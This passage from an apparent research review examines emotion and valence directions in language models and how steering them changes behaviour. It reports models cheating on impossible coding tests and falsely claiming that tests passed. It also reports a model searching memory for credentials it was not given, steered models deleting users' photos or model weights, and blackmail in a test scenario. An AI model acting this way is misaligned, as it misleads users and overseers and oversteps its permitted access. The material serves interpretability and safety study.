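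Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split the direction into two perpendicular parts. The "mood" part is what a combination of 53 emotion directions can reproduce, and it resembles a mixture of desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated. The "task" part is the rest. At the same dose of −0.25, the mood part lowered cheating to 33 per cent and the task part lowered it to 70 per cent.

The whole direction seems to have reduced cheating almost as much as the mood part alone, even though it contained a smaller dose of the mood part. This suggests that the mood and task parts both contribute. The mood part makes up 34 per cent of the direction's squared length, so a dose of −0.25 of the whole direction contains a dose of only about −0.15 of the mood part (−0.25 × √0.34) and about −0.20 of the task part.

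Task badness seems to be unrelated to the value axis. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt that axis in their own model, its cosine with task badness was zero. But the rebuilt axis separated success from failure with an AUC of only 0.71, compared with more than 0.95 in Jiang and colleagues' original test. It may have been a poor copy, so the two signals could still be related.

### Removing the pressure and the information

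At a dose of −0.5, the model never cheated on the first task, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly and falsely reported that the test had passed, sometimes immediately after a failure message. Without the table's last column, this would look like the most successful dose. Users of such a model would receive broken code and be told that it worked.

Ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the problem. The model still solved a solvable version of the same task in all 20 attempts, because there it is right to believe that the test has passed. Its score fell by 5.8 percentage points on school mathematics problems and by 3.7 on a broad knowledge test, while its scores on two other benchmarks hardly changed.

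The signal evidently both pushes the model towards cheating and carries information about failure. Strong steering against desperation also disrupted the model's ability to detect failure, so even a direction built from stories about an emotion carries some of this information. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that developers should test such interventions on tasks where success depends on detecting failure. They would prefer a model that detects its failures without being pushed to cheat. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly suggest training models not to associate failed tests with desperation, which would preserve the information about failure.

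These experiments reversed the signal rather than removing it. Before the model cheated, task badness was about 6 per cent of the hidden state's length. Subtracting 25 per cent takes it to about −19 per cent, far below the level of roughly 1 per cent on solvable tasks. The intervention therefore replaced a sign of failure with a strong sign of success, so it is not very surprising that the model reported success at twice the dose. Setting the activity along the direction to zero would be a fairer test of removal, but it would also be a much smaller change and might have only a small effect on cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their effective doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat, a rise that probably explains only part of the cheating.

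Claude Mythos Preview has another signal with two opposing effects. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Anthropic identified a direction active during unsafe or risky code, and found that both weakening and moderately strengthening it reduced the searching. When it was weakened, the model no longer considered that method. When it was strengthened, the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. The same signal seems to make the model both consider a forbidden action and judge it to be wrong, and an experiment that only weakened or only strengthened the signal would have shown just one of these effects.

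### Does a model cheat to feel better?

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues write that cheating "relieves" the state, because task badness drops afterwards. They worry that rewarding such cheats during training could strengthen the link between pressure and cheating. But the drop may only reflect that the tests have passed, and an honest solution would presumably lower the signal too. Relief would be the motive only if the model cheated because it expected the signal to fall.

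Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction for pain in 25 open-weight models by comparing sentences about painful situations with sentences about fear, other negative emotions and harmless sensations. They then gave Qwen 2.5 models a choice of buttons, in a design based on studies in which animals can give themselves painkillers. Without steering, the models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in at most 5 per cent of trials, compared with 51 to 94 per cent with pain steering or fine-tuning.

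The models pressed the harmful button even when it offered no relief. The largest steered model in the abstract's comparison, with 32 billion parameters, chose a harmful deletion over a harmless one 94 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on factual questions did not change, so steering had not simply confused it. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pain direction disrupts the avoidance of harm more than it makes a model seek an escape. Desperation and task badness might also weaken a model's restraint instead of giving it a new goal. Testing this would require a similar choice between cheats that lower the signal and cheats that don't.

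### Where other models differ

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues repeated their experiments with two more models, and the results were less clear. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, programming problems that it could solve honestly, along with a forbidden function that returned the answer. Task badness was higher in runs that used the function than in runs with honest solutions. But it was just as high in honest failures, so an observer could not use it to predict in which failing runs the model would start cheating.

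Subtracting the task badness direction in GPT-OSS-20B reduced cheating from 18.7 to 4.0 per cent, while adding it had no clear effect. Of two random directions, one left cheating unchanged and the other reduced it to 0.7 per cent. The second random direction also tripled the length of the model's output and raised honest solutions to 60 per cent, apparently because the model reasoned for longer before acting. The reduction from subtracting task badness was therefore not specific to that direction, by the rule that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had set in advance.

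Google's Gemma-4-31B behaved more like Qwen on ImpossibleBench. Task badness rose before the model cheated. The cheating rate was 42 per cent without steering, 56 per cent when task badness was steered at a dose of +0.06, and 20 per cent at −0.12. Random steering with a comparable effect on the model's activity made no significant difference. Steering with desperation did not reduce cheating at the smaller negative dose, but lowered it to 28 per cent at the larger one.

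On a second benchmark, Gemma had to write a business document that a reviewer always rejected, and it could open a competitor's version. It copied that version in 35 per cent of runs without steering, 32 per cent with task badness subtracted and 43 per cent with it added. Neither change was statistically significant. The instructions did not clearly forbid copying, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness drives only cheating that the model recognises as cheating. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and 100 runs per condition could easily be too few to detect a modest effect.

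### Replications in open-weight models

Other researchers have found the valence axis in open-weight models more easily than the effects on behaviour. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs*, extracted emotion directions from two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main axis correlated with human valence ratings at up to 0.76 and 0.83, close to the 0.81 in Claude. In Gemma, valence was clear in the early layers but collapsed towards the later ones, so a researcher who looked at a single late layer might have concluded that it was missing.

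*Gemotions*, a replication in Gemma-4-31B with all 171 emotions, also found valence as the main axis in every layer it examined. The second axis ran from stubborn and vengeful to serene and nostalgic, which does not match arousal well. In the blackmail scenario, the model blackmailed in 86 per cent of trials without steering, 89 per cent with added desperation, 91 per cent with reduced calm and 82 per cent with added calm. All three changes are in the expected direction, but with 100 trials per condition, each could be due to chance. The high rate without steering also left little room for an increase.

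Very small models give even less consistent results. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) steered two Qwen 3.5 models on four questions, each with an honest option and a shortcut. In the 2-billion-parameter model, a "pressure" direction raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8 to 58.7 per cent, and a "calm" direction lowered it to 44.8. In the 0.8-billion-parameter model, pressure lowered the shortcut's probability from 15.8 to 11.8 per cent, and calm raised it to 27.2. Four questions are too few to explain the reversal. The prompts used to create the pressure direction also told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, so the direction may represent permission to cheat as much as stress.

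Emotion steering can also have little effect on performance. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) tested how it affected an agent's success at hacking challenges. After one set of runs, steering toward calm appeared to raise the success rate by 6.4 percentage points. After ten sets, the gain was 2.1 points for calm and 2.0 for desperation, and both could be chance. The two steering directions are partly opposed (cosine −0.41), so similar gains from both are hard to explain as an effect of emotion. The experiment measured ability rather than cheating, but the drop in calm's apparent effect suggests that results from the small samples in several of these studies may also be unreliable.

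Experimenters can put pressure on a model through its prompt, without directly changing its internal activity. In 600 runs of impossible coding tasks with five models, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that pressure in the prompt raised the odds of cheating by a factor of 1.76. This would raise a 50 per cent chance of cheating to 64 per cent, although the confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a factor of about 3. The models clearly explained the conflict in the task to the user in only 27 per cent of the runs in which they cheated. Their earlier answers about hypothetical dilemmas were also a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in those answers, but cheated in 86 per cent of the impossible tasks.

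## Whether the states found in language models play the role of valence

Steering a model towards desperation can make it cheat, and steering it towards pain can make it delete a user's photos. But a direction can have such effects without playing the role that pleasant and unpleasant states play in an animal. In October 2026, Williams drew on philosophy and animal research to list what that role includes. Williams then compared the list with the studies of emotion directions in Claude and the welfare axis from the emoji maze, and with a study of which conversations models say they prefer. The comparison concerns functional valence and does not address consciousness.

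### Conditions that current models meet

Williams begins with conditions that are easy to meet. A valenced state is internal, is either pleasant or unpleasant, and varies in strength. It is also temporary. The pain of a stubbed toe rises sharply and fades, unlike the belief that stubbing a toe hurts. The state also has regular triggers, which produce it whether or not anyone asks the subject how it feels.

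The states in all three studies meet these conditions. For example, Claude's emotion directions changed gradually as the dose of painkiller described in a message increased, although nobody had asked the model about its feelings. But a model might respond to the topic of a message rather than to whether the news is good.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, tested this in three small models with 100 sets of messages. In one set, the user reports being accepted by a PhD programme, being rejected by it, or just receiving an email about it. The score was the average log-probability that the model's reply would begin with words such as "congratulations", minus the average for words such as "noted" and "sorry". Good news scored higher than the neutral message, and bad news scored lower, in 69, 80 and 85 per cent of sets in the three models.

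Venkatesh compares these figures with a chance rate of 50 per cent, which seems too high. A model that responded only to the topic would move in the same direction both times and never pass, and a model that moved at random would pass 25 per cent of the time. The result is good evidence that the models were not responding to topic alone, but they could still be reacting to single words such as "rejected".

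Venkatesh located the response using activation patching, which copies the network's activity from one run into another, one layer at a time. Good news had its largest effect 53 to 66 per cent of the way through the network, and bad news 14 to 27 per cent of the way through. Venkatesh suggests that the two involve separate processes rather than being opposite ends of one axis, but also that words for bad outcomes may be easier to recognise. Adding the good-news direction made at least 92 per cent of neutral prompts score higher, and subtracting it made 70 to 84 per cent score lower. The bad-news direction had only a weak effect in two models and the opposite of the expected effect in the third.

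Williams doesn't find it very surprising that models meet these conditions, because models often write as if things please or upset them, and something inside them must produce that text. A desire, a belief or a part in a play could also have a sign, a strength and regular triggers.

### More of this, less of that

Pleasure moves an animal to continue or repeat what it is doing, and displeasure moves it to stop. The resulting action may change the world, as when someone lets go of a hot pan, or only the state itself, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache.

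Of the three studies, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, came closest to testing this. They put pairs of conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in them, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". From the answers they gave each conversation a utility, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. In a model of this kind, the chance of preferring conversation A to conversation B is

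P(A over B) = Φ[ (μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²) ]

where Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability, with 0 giving 50 per cent. On the published scale, coding scores 0.70 and tedious tasks score −0.33. If both had a standard deviation of 1, a model would prefer the coding conversation 77 per cent of the time.

Ren and colleagues then told models that they could end a conversation at any point by calling a function. Models used it more in conversations with lower predicted utility, although the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams offers another explanation. Developers teach models which requests are inappropriate, and that judgement could make a model both end a conversation and describe it as sad. There is some support for this in the scale. Attempts to get around a model's safety training score −1.63, violent threats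 −1.33 and help with fraud −1.13. But writing filler text for search engines scores −1.17, and models presumably don't learn to refuse that.

A small probe predicted the models' preferences from their internal activity with 82.9 per cent accuracy, almost as well as the fitted utilities (84.6 per cent). Williams suggests steering along the probe's direction while keeping the conversation the same. If the model then ended conversations more often, the internal state would be a cause of the behaviour and not just a correlate.

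There is also some evidence of approach behaviour. Richard Ren told Fortune (2026) that an image optimised to suit a model's preferences made the model less likely to end a conversation. In another experiment, models chose repeatedly among four doors and came to prefer the one with such an image behind it. Williams objects that the door leads to an attractive picture, whereas a painkiller acts on the state itself. None of the three studies let a model change its own state directly.

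In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a valence direction from short passages about states such as contentment and dread. They then told OLMo-2-32B, an open-weight model, that an unexplained "adjustment" could affect its replies, and gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to clear it.

| Steering that the experimenters imposed | Share of turns on which the model cleared it |
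|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | About 35% |
| Negative, half strength | About 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random direction | About 7% |

The model sometimes cleared negative steering in the same reply where it denied having personal experiences. It did not seek out positive steering in the same way. It applied the adjustment at the first opportunity in 13.5 per cent of conversations after full positive steering and in 10 per cent after none, a difference that could be due to chance.

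This is close to Williams's proposed "painkiller test", but it lacks one control. On each turn the model also wrote about how things were going, so it may have cleared the steering because its own words looked wrong. In Williams's version, the model would choose again without writing anything in between. The result contrasts with that of Tagliabue and colleagues, whose pain-steered models pressed harmful buttons even when the buttons offered no relief.

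### Learning from an outcome and choosing between options

An injured, hungry animal has to weigh rest against food, which it can't do by counting. Many theorists think the brain converts such options into a common currency of value, and some think that valence is that currency. Williams distinguishes two ways this could work. An unpleasant meal may lower the value a diner stores for a restaurant, which affects later choices. Valence would then be a learning-phase currency, playing the role of the reward r in the update V ← V + α(r − V). Alternatively, the diner may pick the restaurant that feels better to think about. Valence would then be a decision-phase currency, like the values that the softmax rule compares. The stored value V can't be valence, because valence is a passing state.

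Consistent choices are not enough to establish either kind. An economist can describe anyone whose choices are consistent enough as maximising a utility, whatever mechanism produces those choices. The utilities that Ren and colleagues fitted could be a summary of this sort. The same problem affects an earlier paper, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), in which models played for points and the prompt attached a stated amount of pain or pleasure to some options. A model can weigh a penalty stated in the prompt without being in any corresponding state.

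Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for a decision-phase currency in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs drawn from 6,000 tasks, calculated a utility for each task, and trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activity. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87. They then added the probe's direction to the model's activity over the text of one task and subtracted it over the text of the other. When the change was only 6 per cent of the activity's usual size, the model chose the task with the added direction about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when the signs were reversed. A random direction had no effect.

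When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction, however, the model still made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs, even when they removed it at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction left only 75 to 96 per cent of choices unchanged. The model evidently has other ways of comparing tasks, so the direction can control a choice without being necessary for it. It therefore fails the removal test for a counterpart, at least on its own. Removing several directions together would be a fairer test of the whole mechanism.

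The steering result may not hold in larger models either. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted preferences even better, with a correlation of 0.94, but steering from one extreme to the other changed the chance of choosing a task by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Gilg and colleagues point out that the larger model sends each token through only some of its parts, which can weaken steering.

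There is less evidence of a learning-phase currency. The welfare axis responds to outcomes the model has just reached, which is when a learning signal should occur, but the maze study didn't test whether activity along the axis changed the model's later choices.

Berg and Kaiser have since supplied part of what was missing. Without steering, a model "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2, six times each and wrote a few sentences about every visit. Berg and Kaiser then had the model process this text again, steering it only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model where it wanted to continue.

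The words were identical in every condition, so any difference had to come from the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the zone and negative steering made it less likely, in proportion to the steering strength. The effect was robust in five of seven models and grew with repeated exposure. In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was nearly absent before the model's final training and appeared mainly during direct preference optimization.

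A temporary state thus had a lasting effect that influenced a later choice, as a learning-phase signal should. But the experimenters supplied the state, and nobody has shown that a model's own successes and failures have such effects. The experiment also didn't test whether the model corrects an expectation according to the size of the error, as in the update rule above.

### Whose state it is

Claude's emotion directions seem to lack what Williams calls "mineness", the feature that makes a person's headache their own in a way that their belief about a friend's headache isn't. Claude uses one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or a character in a story. Lacking mineness doesn't rule out valence, since people probably also use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's. If the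 assistant's emotions have some special status, it must come from a mechanism that researchers haven't yet found.

The pain direction is a better candidate. Tagliabue and colleagues measured its activity in 420 short conversations. On a standardised scale, it averaged 0.43 when a user mistreated the model, −0.60 when the user was suffering, and −0.35 in neutral conversations. When they rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves ("I'm an idiot"), activity rose only about half as far above neutral. But they measured it just before the model replied, so the direction could represent the pain of whoever speaks next. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found the same pattern in some early and middle layers, but contrary results in late ones.

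Berg and Kaiser tested whether it matters whose visits they were by attributing them to someone called Maya. Steering during Maya's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in three models. It also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had visited neither zone, would choose. The model seems to store something like "K7 is a bad place" rather than a record of how its own visits went. When the model and Maya both made visits in one conversation, though, the model's choice depended somewhat more on its own.

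Asking a model about its internal state is not a reliable way to identify that state. Ferrara added the pain direction to models' activations while they did neutral tasks and asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials with steering, although a probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly at the point where the model began its report. Two smaller models learned to report the state correctly after special training, so the information was available even though their ordinary reports didn't use it. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on what models say about their happiness.

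### Rival readings

If these states aren't valence, they may be one of several other things, which predict different behaviour.

| What the state might be | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| A belief about success | It follows the evidence about the task |
| A preference | It ranks the options, but the model doesn't act to change the state itself |
| Part of a role | It changes when the model plays a different character |
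| A representation of anyone's emotion | It responds to a user's distress as much as to the model's own situation |
| Functional valence | The model acts to end or prolong it, and it affects judgements about unrelated things |

Different directions probably belong in different rows. The welfare axis and the value axis look most like beliefs about success, which can differ from valence, since people often grow more anxious as a goal comes within reach. Gilg and colleagues' direction fits a preference, and Claude's emotion directions fit a representation of anyone's emotion. The removal of negative steering in OLMo-2-32B is the best evidence so far for the last row, but it comes from one model.

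The role-play reading has two versions. In one, a model pretends only when something prompts it to. For example, if someone asks which conversation made it happier, the wording implies that it can be happy, and the model may play along. In the other, the assistant is itself a character that the model learned to play in training, so all its apparent feelings are part of the role.

Gilg and colleagues found that a model's preferences change with the character it plays. By default, their probe scored harmless responses 4.52 points above harmful ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil character, the probe scored harmful responses 1.15 points higher. The scores of a comparison probe, which used a separate model to read only the text, did not reverse. Yet steering along the first probe's direction could make a model choose a task that went against its character, so the direction doesn't simply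 measure obedience to the prompt.

Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, two members of that team, have argued elsewhere that if AI systems have mental states at all, the states belong to the characters. In that case, we would expect even a genuine state to change with the character. Williams replies that a few localised features seem to select a model's character, which is more like an actor holding a part in mind than a human personality, but calls this argument far from conclusive. Changing the character can therefore show whether a state belongs to the underlying model, but not whether a character's state is real or fictional.

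### Whether the distinction matters in practice

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that whether a model has emotions or only represents them may not matter for understanding its behaviour. A model that convincingly plays a desperate character can still blackmail someone. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) also takes a practical view. It proposes three tests for attributing such a state, though a thoroughly learned role could pass them all. Several measures should agree, the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a model fine-tuned to strengthen or weaken the state should still differ from the original when both read the same conversation.

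Williams accepts that role-play can be as dangerous, but argues that the readings predict different triggers and remedies. For example, a coding agent might cheat when its "desperate" direction is active. If the direction represents anyone's emotion, including the user's, a distressed user could trigger cheating on a task that is going well. If it is part of a role, a prompt that changes the character might stop the cheating. If it is a belief about success, changing the character should do little, and suppressing the belief could stop the agent from noticing its failures, as happened with strong steering against task badness. If it is functional valence, the agent might also learn to disable whatever causes it, including a valid test.

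### Tests that would help

Moods and emotions also bias thought. In a bad mood, people and other animals notice threats more, remember more bad events, react more strongly to losses and expect worse from ambiguous cues. Williams points out that none of the three studies tested for these effects. Steering along the value axis does make a model more optimistic about its unfinished solution, but the axis tracks that optimism, so the result doesn't show an effect on unrelated judgements. Intense pain also disrupts people's attention. Steering a model towards pain left its accuracy on factual questions unchanged, which is weak evidence against a similar effect, since recalling facts takes little sustained attention.

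An experimenter could adapt the ambiguous-tone test used with rats. Williams suggests collecting ambiguous items that a model interprets favourably about half the time, then steering along a candidate direction to see whether the proportion changes. It would be better to induce the state through the model's own success or failure than through steering. The model could attempt ten solvable or ten impossible coding tasks, then read that a manager wants to discuss someone's report and estimate the chance that the news is good. As with rats, varying the stakes would help separate how likely the model thinks an outcome is from how much it values that outcome. Even a clear result could be role-play, because the text models learn from describes how people in bad moods judge things. Repeating the test with the model playing several characters would show how much the bias depends on the character.

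To test whether the welfare axis works as a reward signal during learning, Williams proposes putting an untrained model in the emoji maze without verbal feedback. The experimenter would steer the model up the axis after it moves to the ruler, strongly down after it moves to the card index, and slightly down after it steps onto a receipt. If the axis works as a reward signal, the model should learn to seek the ruler, continue for a while after the steering stops, and change its preference if the experimenter swaps the signals. A converse experiment would give ordinary verbal feedback but hold the axis constant whenever the feedback arrives. If the model still learned just as quickly, it would not need the axis to learn from rewards.
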